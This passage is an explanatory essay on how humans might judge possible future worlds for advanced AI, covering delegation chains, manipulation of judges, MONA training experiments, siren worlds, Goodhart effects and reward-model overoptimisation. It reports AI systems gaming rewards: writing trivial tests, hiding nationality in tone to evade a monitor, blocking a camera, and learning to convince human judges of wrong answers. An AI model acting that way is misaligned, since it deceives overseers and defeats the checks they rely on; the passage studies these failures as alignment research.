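The newer proposal needs only what Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation, where the questions already make sense to the person asking and the answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. Suppose Bob correctly names the capital of France, but a tiny machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produced the answer. The AI must not say that Bob remembered it from school. It doesn't have to explain the machine, and it can even say that something happened that is beyond the judge's understanding.

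Narrow elicitation therefore leaves out much of what a judge of World A would need to know. It could get an AI to reveal that the happy people on camera are actors, but not whether some unfamiliar form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues say that asking how good an action's consequences are is far beyond the scope of narrow elicitation.

### From tomorrow to the far future

They propose to get from these narrow answers to a judgement of the far future through a chain of delegates:

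1. The judge considers what might happen to them over the next 24 hours, using the AI's answers to find out what each possible tomorrow is really like.
2. The judge picks the person in those tomorrows whose decisions they would most trust. This is usually a version of themselves, but it could be somebody else, for example if the judge is about to die.
3. That delegate picks another delegate in the same way, and the process repeats many times.
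4. Later delegates have learned enough to have opinions about the far future. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

At the start, the judge might compare two versions of themselves tomorrow, one where the AI locks the door tonight and one where it doesn't. If only the version with the unlocked door has missed a meal, the judge will probably choose the other. They don't try to work out how locking the door will affect the next century.

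Each delegate has lived longer than the one before and may have learned something, whereas the copies of Hugh in HCH all start with the same knowledge.

Christiano has also described the chain in years. He doesn't expect to be able to tell whether things are going well for a person in 2030, so he would ask a person in 2029 whether 2030 looks good. He would rely on a person in 2028 to recognise whether 2029 is going well, and so whether the person in 2029 is worth asking. A judge in 2026 therefore only has to decide whether the person in 2027 is safe, healthy and still able to think things through. If Worlds A and B are two ways things could be in 2100, no one compares them until after about seventy handovers.

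The AI has to act long before distant delegates decide what they want, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict those wishes in any detail. Until people decide, it only has to keep them safe and acquire "flexible influence", meaning resources and power useful for almost any purpose. Christiano and colleagues assume that this is compatible with keeping people reasonably happy, that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable.

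If World A leaves people free to change course and World B doesn't, the AI can prefer A without knowing what people will do with their freedom. But if both worlds are equally safe and free, and the choice between them can't wait, the AI's scores of 0.71 and 0.64 are predictions of what the last delegate in the chain would say. That verdict defines the right answer, but today's judge can't check the scores against it because it won't be available before the choice has to be made.

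### A hundred handovers

A handover is sound if the new delegate deserves the previous one's trust. If each handover is sound with probability 0.99, and failures are independent, the probability that a hundred handovers are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For that to reach 95 per cent, each handover would have to be sound with probability 0.9995.

Shorter steps are easier to judge, because a person changes less in a day than in a year, but there are more of them. If yearly handovers were sound 99 per cent of the time, daily handovers would be as reliable over a year only if no more than about one in 36,000 failed.

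A single failure may not be permanent. Suppose each later delegate has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that the chain has gone wrong and correcting it. The probability that the current delegate is trustworthy then levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 83 per cent. This depends on untrustworthy delegates wanting to correct the chain. Someone who has become less honest may still want to, but someone whose values have changed completely may see nothing to correct.

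Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could add up, but they consider the risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that this leads somewhere good. Christiano finds the process a bit scary but doesn't think it is worse than the status quo.

The comparison is fair if the AI only protects people while they live much as they do now, but weaker if it offers them a choice among thousands of possible versions of tomorrow. The delegate who looks most trustworthy out of thousands could be someone whose faults are unusually well hidden. Christiano and colleagues recognise this risk and say a judge might do better to delegate to a random member of some group of possible people than to a single favourite.

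### Foresight and hindsight

Manipulation could also corrupt the chain. Christiano and colleagues imagine somebody watching a ten-second advertisement from a brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. If the AI takes that person's verdict as final, showing them the advertisement would count as an excellent decision.

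Let w(a) be the world that results from action a, J₀ the score today's judge gives a world, and Jₐ the score from the people who live in the world after a. Foresight evaluation rewards the AI according to J₀(w(a)). Hindsight evaluation uses Jₐ(w(a)), so the AI can raise its score by improving the world or by changing the people who judge it. Suppose an honest plan leads to a world that both today's judge and its inhabitants score at 0.7, while the advertisement leads to a world that today's judge scores at 0.3 and its inhabitants score at 0.95. The honest plan then scores higher under foresight evaluation, but the advertisement scores higher under hindsight evaluation.

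Foresight can unintentionally turn into hindsight. A judge looking at a prediction of 2100 may find its technologies and customs so strange that the only clear fact is that people there say they are happy. If the judge relies on that, or mainly reads reports the inhabitants have written about their own world, the verdict again comes from people the AI may have manipulated.

The chain is meant to prevent this by never requiring anyone to look far ahead. Its designers also want each delegate to compare possible futures other than their own, so that the AI would gain nothing by making the people in a future easy to please.

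This still doesn't catch the advertisement, because the viewer seems normal the next day. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible versions of the viewer. Suppose the viewer could have watched any of a thousand advertisements and doesn't care which. If 999 of the resulting people dislike a world full of paperclips and one loves it, the AI should go by what the 999 think, even if no one can say how the manipulation worked.

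But the majority isn't always right. In another of their examples, small changes to the air slowly drive people mad. If an AI considered many possible atmospheres, most versions of the judge would be mad, and ordinary air would look like the exception. Their proposed remedy is to give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They call the whole approach a best guess that needs much more work.

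Christiano would have judges decide in advance which influences they want and allow only those, rather than expect them to recognise each attempt at manipulation. He concedes that it may be hard to separate welcome persuasion from the kind an AI adviser makes possible, because people's views develop through contact with others who are competing for attention and status.

### Delegates who would rather exist

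One reader objected that the chain could lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI that is good at gaining power needs to predict likely futures, but it may be unable to predict what a person in a strange and improbable one would say. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates who closely resemble the people who will really exist, and ideally can't be told apart from them. He is wary of very alien delegates because the AI would find them hard to reason about and they might behave strangely.

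The reader also asked how the AI would find out what the last delegate thinks about a decision someone has to make today. That delegate is busy with their own life. The AI could imagine copying them into a virtual room and explaining the question, but the copy would know it wasn't living in the real world, which was one of the faults of the 2012 version.

In Christiano's answer, the AI only asks each delegate what they want their own future to look like. If it can't give them that because it made poor choices earlier, it goes back and considers a different course. The delegates don't need to know about this.

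Christiano admits that the strong form of this may not work. A wiser delegate might realise that something in their past was a mistake, but also that if they report it, the AI will choose another course and they will never exist. They might then prefer to say that all is well. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason. Christiano says it isn't clear how to handle this, though he thinks many other ways of defining values have the same problem in a worse form. The 83 per cent figure depends on delegates correcting earlier failures. If they keep quiet to protect their own existence, the chance that a hundred handovers end well drops back towards 37 per cent.

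### Approving actions

People could also judge the AI's next action instead of whole worlds. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, another of Christiano's essays, describes an agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate it if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur may pass up actions whose benefits Hugh could never anticipate, while an agent that pursued good outcomes directly might take them. This makes Arthur less effective but easier to oversee.

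Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly applies ideal deliberation to actions instead of worlds, judging them by how good they would seem after long reflection. Actions are "close to home" compared with worlds, which are "complex and massive objects", so a person might be able to judge an action without first becoming somebody very different.

Wentworth's objection to ranking actions, that people can't work out all their effects, applies here too. If one policy leads to World A and another to World B, a judge who ranks the policies by their results still has to compare the two worlds. *Indirect decision theory* accepts that the person has to understand the consequences, but argues that this isn't a serious obstacle because the person only has to be as wise as the AI. A benefit that neither of them can foresee won't affect what the AI does. This argument may work for an idealised person,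 but an actual judge is usually less wise than the AI about an action's consequences.

Judging actions can remove the AI's reason to carry out long plans that nobody understands, and this advantage doesn't depend on the judge's wisdom.

### Plans that people can follow

Engineers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns to repeat what earns reward. If a task has several steps, the system normally learns to maximise the total reward:

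r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that brings little reward now can be worth taking because it leads to more later. Because of this, a system learns to plan, but it can also learn to use an early step to weaken the checks on a later one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method from Google DeepMind that removes this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the system maximises only

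rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to take actions that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA judges the tests only by the first reward, which is 1 either way, so it doesn't favour easy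 ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on good tests that it had never seen.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still used nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it had learned to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed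 only the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the overseer's approval. Accurate approval worked best, but even with large errors they could find a planning length that gave good performance without cheating.

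The result most relevant to judging whole worlds comes from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval, instead of having an overseer predict whether a rewritten application would be useful. The hidden signals about nationality came back. Like hindsight evaluation, approval that depends on results rewards whatever produced them.

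Handing the judgement to somebody more capable can recreate the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to estimate how useful each rewritten application will be. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the designers wouldn't want it. A chain of delegates could fail the same way if later delegates are better at predicting what will succeed than at explaining why.

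MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter someone in one reply, and the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its next action. Each step must therefore be small enough for a person to evaluate. The method also rules out some excellent plans. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems much more capable than today's. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think developers can usually detect and fix cheating in those.

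With such an AI, people would approve the steps that lead to World A without ever ranking World A against World B. That protects them from a plan whose purpose they can't see, but they could still end up in a world they wouldn't have chosen. Suppose the judges of each year approve giving up 1 per cent of their remaining liberty for a little more safety. Each decision may seem reasonable at the time, but after 74 years people would have less than half the liberty they started with.

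## What happens when worlds are selected for passing the check

The judges in that example approve each step, but nobody picks the steps to win their approval. An AI could instead use a judge for selection, searching many possible worlds for the one the judge would like most and trying to bring it about. In an audit, the judge evaluates worlds that someone produced for other reasons. A judge can be good enough for an audit and still be dangerous to use for selection.

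Suppose one possible world in a million is horrifying but looks perfect to the judge. If an auditor shows the judge 1,000 random worlds, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them is of this kind. If an AI searches a billion worlds for those that look best to the judge, it will find about a thousand of this kind and rank them all at the top of its list, even though the judge is just as reliable as in the audit.

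### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a malicious superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, with a plan for reaching each one. It is constrained to do this honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to show. It designs a siren world, which hides enormous suffering but is irresistible to anyone who inspects it.

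Armstrong describes how he might be fooled by such a world. At first it looks complicated and frightening, but something in it makes him want to look closer. As he does, he seems to learn what he really values, and he takes each doubt as more proof of how well the AI understands him. Meanwhile the suffering continues at a level of complexity he will never be able to understand.

Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything that goes into judging a possible world, including the judge's values, follow-up questions, yardsticks and summaries, and any clever plans for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future, so a huge number of worlds will look the same under inspection. That doesn't prove that any of them is terrible, but Armstrong thinks a superintelligence could probably find one that is, unless the criteria already contained a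 full account of what people value.

The argument doesn't depend on the malicious AI. Any siren world it could design is one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them will reach it even if the searcher means no harm. One commenter doubted that siren worlds would be common, since a world that contains both misery and the machinery to hide it is more complicated than a happy one. Armstrong agreed that they are rare, but said that this doesn't matter when the search is for the highest score.

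Such a search is also likely to find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds. These rank high because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. They may be terrible in other respects, even though nobody has deliberately hidden anything. For example, people in a marketing world might spend nearly all their time announcing that they are happy in case somebody is watching, which people in a truly good world don't do.

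Adding checks changes what the search aims at but doesn't remove the problem. If worlds must pass a summary check, then a program's check, and finally a person's judgement, the search will favour worlds that pass the first two and appeal to the person.

Random sampling detects more than Armstrong's argument might suggest. A judge who reads even 100 randomly drawn lives will almost certainly notice if a tenth of the inhabitants are being tortured, so a siren world can pass only if its victims are rare or the accounts of their lives read well. Accounts of terrible lives can read well if they show only what an observer would see, or if the harm is of a kind the judge can't recognise.

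Christiano's 2012 definition of a person's considered values had partly prompted the post. He objected that he had used brute-force search only to find descriptions of physics and human brains, not good worlds. He also didn't see why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful AI is enough for a powerful search, but that an AI would have to come close to solving the whole problem of values to evaluate worlds excellently.

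### Is a high score still good news?

Several commenters accepted that the best-looking world probably isn't the best world, but denied that it is likely to be bad. One defined A as how good a world really is and B as the judge's score, the best available estimate of A. The two functions peak in different places, but A isn't necessarily low where B peaks. Lowering the required score lets in some better worlds and some worse ones. If B is any good as an estimate, worlds with lower scores should be worse on average.

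Armstrong replied that effort spent on B takes effort away from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. He also asked readers to imagine two superintelligences competing for a high score on some scale. One looks after independently happy people and doesn't aggressively compel them. The other controls puppets that can appear to do or feel anything, so it can always produce whatever the scale rewards.

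Another commenter thought this ignored how closely good things are connected. Engineers who design a car for speed and efficiency will make it aerodynamic even if nobody asks them to. In the same way, a society with excellent education, freedom and equality would probably have little crime. Someone answered that the car needn't be aerodynamic if the designer can remove the air.

A simple case shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the people in a world have 100 units of effort to divide between making lives good and making them look good. Each unit spent on making lives good adds 1 to both the real value and the judge's score. Each unit spent on appearances adds s to the score and nothing to the real value. If s is 0.8, the highest-scoring world spends everything on making lives good and is also the best world. If s is 1.5, the highest-scoring world spends everything on appearances,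 so it scores 150 but has a real value of 0.

Even when s is 1.5, a high score can be good evidence among worlds that nobody has optimised. Most of these worlds waste much of their effort, and those that waste less tend to have both better lives and better appearances. The relation reverses only near the top, where better appearances mean worse lives. So the commenters can be right about ordinary worlds while Armstrong is right about the highest-scoring world from a long search. They then disagree about whether faking a good life takes less effort than providing one, which depends on how well the judge can tell the difference.

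### The best of a thousand worlds

Selection can work well if errors in the score are unrelated to a world's real value. Let V be the real value, X the judge's error and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 worlds averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because V and X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

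E[V | U = u] = u/2

The winning world is therefore worth about 2.3. The judge overrates it by a factor of two, but it is still far better than a random world, which is worth 0 on average. A perfect judge would have found one worth 3.2. If the AI searches a million worlds, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Longer searches keep finding better worlds, though each improvement takes a much longer search than the last.

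Selection helps less when the judge is less accurate. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 worlds scores about 10.2 but has a true value of about 1.0. Selection still does no harm, so the commenters' objection is correct for this sort of error.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how often very large errors occur. In the normal model, a world could score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely, because in a normal distribution one draw of 10 is far rarer than two draws of 5.

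Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, while real value stays normal. Among a million worlds, the largest error will be around 100 and the largest real value only about 5, so the world with the largest error gets the top score. Since the error is unrelated to value, that world is on average no better than one picked at random. Among ten worlds, the largest error is only about 2, so a high score still carries some information about value.

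Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They consider accepting only options that score at least t, and let t rise without limit. A wider search for the top score raises the bar in much the same way. The expected gain in real value vanishes if

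- X and V are independent and V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them alone is usually responsible, and
- large values of V are much rarer than large errors, so that for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0.

If instead large errors become rare fast enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected real value of the accepted options grows without limit. Normal errors become rare this fast. This result again requires independence.

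Neither theorem produces a siren world. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, the chosen world is only average. It can be worse than average only if the error is related to value, as it is when hiding harm raises the score. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice. They also show that a natural weaker assumption, that the judge is right on average at every level of real value, isn't enough for selection to find high-value worlds. In their example, the judge makes errors only about worlds with a value between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those worlds, so however high the score, the chosen world is worth little more than 1.

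A judge who scores worlds from 0 to 1, as in the example of 0.71 and 0.64, can't make an enormous error, so the errors can't have heavy tails. But if the best worlds all score near 1, the scores barely distinguish a good world from an excellent one, and a siren world can score near 1 too.

### Measurements on reward models

Nobody can measure how selection works out for whole worlds, but researchers have measured it for chatbot answers. As early as 2016, an AI playing a racing game learned to collect a high score without finishing the course. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect systematically, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, selected answers with the smaller models, and scored those answers with the gold one.

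They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is 0 if the system answers as it did before and grows as its answers differ more from the old ones. Picking the best of n answers gives a K of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gold score at first rose in proportion to √K. Past some point it stopped rising or fell, although the smaller model's own score kept rising. This decline is known as overoptimisation.

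The normal model predicts the rise, since the largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). It doesn't predict the fall, because in that model more selection always helps. Heavy tails could explain a return to average, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 chatbot-written passages, and also searched for text that would get an extreme score. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found no extreme scores. They couldn't rule out heavy tails, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. But they think the fall more likely happens because errors and real quality are related, so that the features that raise a score undeservedly also make the answer worse. If so, the commenters' assumption that errors are unrelated to quality already fails for chatbots.

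The most recent measurements concern how much human judgement a given amount of selection needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained imitators with 0.6 to 4 billion. They took 1,000 requests to chatbots, generated 600 answers to each, and had the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs. If M is the number of comparisons, the improvement was roughly proportional to

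√min(ln M, K)

This formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. It held for imitators of different sizes, for noisy comparisons, and for two ways of selecting answers.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a model in which the values of all options are independent normal draws. In that model, the formula limits what M comparisons can achieve, however they are used. Selection stops helping once K passes about ln M, and stronger selection risks overoptimisation. Doubling the greatest possible gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion. This is discouraging if each comparison is between two worlds and takes a judge a week. On these figures, a thousand comparisons could support a search through thousands of worlds, but not trillions. A value estimate might generalise better across worlds than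 the theoretical model allows, though the imitators in the experiment could also generalise and still followed the formula.

Engineers meet the same limit when they sample many answers from a model and use a reward model to pick the best one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a model gets a problem right one time in ten, 50 attempts will include a correct answer 99.5 per cent of the time. A perfect reward model would find it. With actual reward models, according to the guide, accuracy levels off or falls after roughly 64 to 256 attempts. This is a rule of thumb, and the number surely depends on the task and the reward model.

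Some theorists are more pessimistic about open-ended goals. In a 2026 analysis cited by Aouad and colleagues, Marklund and others conclude that an agent that selects among a very large number of outcomes by their consequences will, with high probability, do catastrophically badly.

### Answers that convince people

In the experiments with gold models, the gold score is correct by definition, so the experiments measure how far an imitator departs from the judge, but not how far the judge departs from the truth. For possible worlds, the judge's departure from the truth is the larger worry, as in the story of the hidden genocide.

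A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that marketing worlds were a case of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data instead of the underlying pattern. Armstrong thought the comparison was close but not exact, because the AI in his example has learned well what people approve of, rather than what is good. More data usually fixes overfitting, but it would only make this AI better at winning approval.

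Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with human judges in 2024. They trained language models in the usual way, on rewards meant to reflect human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs.

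The people in this study were short of time, and a more careful judge would have caught more of the errors. But someone judging a whole world always has even less time relative to what there is to check. The researchers knew that people had been fooled because they could run the programs afterwards, which can't be done with a possible world. The reward hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw in 2026 follows the same pattern, with an AI as the judge.

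### Searching less

Armstrong suggests searching less hard, by deciding in advance what would count as an acceptable world and choosing at random among the acceptable ones. Siren and marketing worlds score highest, but ordinary acceptable worlds far outnumber them. A reader called Lumifer proposed taking the first acceptable world found, and Armstrong thought this better than his own idea of finding the best of a limited number.

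A third possibility is to rank the options and draw one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, giving each an equal chance. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, named a system that does this a quantilizer. With a 1 per cent cutoff, any kind of world is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from all the options. If one option in a million is a disaster, the chance of choosing a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, even if every disaster gets a perfect score.

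Suppose one world in a million is a siren with a score of 10 and a real value of −100, and the rest follow the normal model as before.

| Method | Chance of choosing a siren | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 worlds | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Best of 1,000,000 worlds | 63% | −62 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 0.01% | 1.9 |
| First world to score 3 or more | 0.006% | 1.7 |

The cautious methods give up a little value but are much safer than the long search. A short search for the top score does best here, though the ranking depends on how common sirens are. If one world in 10,000 is a siren, the highest-scoring of 1,000 worlds has an average value of about −7, while the first to score 3 or more still averages 1.2. Armstrong makes a similar point with invented numbers. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, a search of 10¹⁰² worlds will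 almost certainly include an acceptable world and no siren or marketing world. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't say how long a search can safely be.

All these methods also assume that bad worlds which look good are rare to begin with. One commenter doubted this, because people who try to build a well-meaning AI are more likely to get it slightly wrong than exactly right, and a world run by the slightly wrong version might look excellent. If one world in 1,000 is good and two in 1,000 only look good, the first world that passes the check will be bad two times in three. The odds are the same for a world chosen at random from all those that pass.

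Another commenter was horrified by the approach, which seemed to them to mean pursuing the wrong goal less effectively instead of finding the right one. That description is fair, but it still makes sense to pursue a goal less hard if you know it is slightly wrong and can't tell where. In a later exchange, Armstrong largely agreed that it is better to build what people know about their own uncertainty into the goal, but he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

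### Twenty-five decisions

Random worlds are mostly worthless, so a short search through them finds little. Armstrong guesses that finding good ones might take a trillion tries. He therefore proposes considering only worlds that would follow from real choices. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future, such as which charities to support, there are 2²⁵ possible combinations, or about 33.6 million. He thinks a set this small is unlikely to include a marketing world, and is much more likely to include an acceptable world than the same number of random worlds would be.

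The second part is plausible because, as a commenter pointed out, the futures that could realistically follow from human decisions already reflect a great deal of human effort to make life better. That effort draws on everything people care about, including things the inspection criteria leave out. A search through all possible worlds loses the benefit of that effort.

However, one judge spending a week on each of the 33.6 million worlds would still need about 645,000 years. An AI would have to do most of the ranking by predicting the judge's verdicts, which would reintroduce the imitator's errors. Ten decisions would leave 1,024 worlds, which twenty judges could inspect in a year at the same pace. In the normal model, going from 25 decisions to ten reduces the winner's real value from about 3.9 to 2.3, which seems a small loss in exchange for having people inspect every option.

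Armstrong adds a condition he calls absolutely crucial: none of the 25 decisions may lead to an AI that itself tries to do well under inspection. A commenter shows how easily a decision could break this condition. Suppose one decision is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and the money would help it build an AI that wants only to make paperclips. That AI will exist only if the judge picks its future, so it has a reason to make that future look attractive. It could cover the Earth with persuasive billboards in case the inspector looks at a random spot. Even a short, honest search could therefore include a world designed to pass the inspection.

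Limits on search are also easy to undo without noticing. If a judge looks at the best of 1,000 worlds, finds it disappointing and asks for another thousand, and does this every working day for four years, the AI will have searched about a million worlds. If one world in a million is a siren, the chance that the search includes at least one rises from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent.
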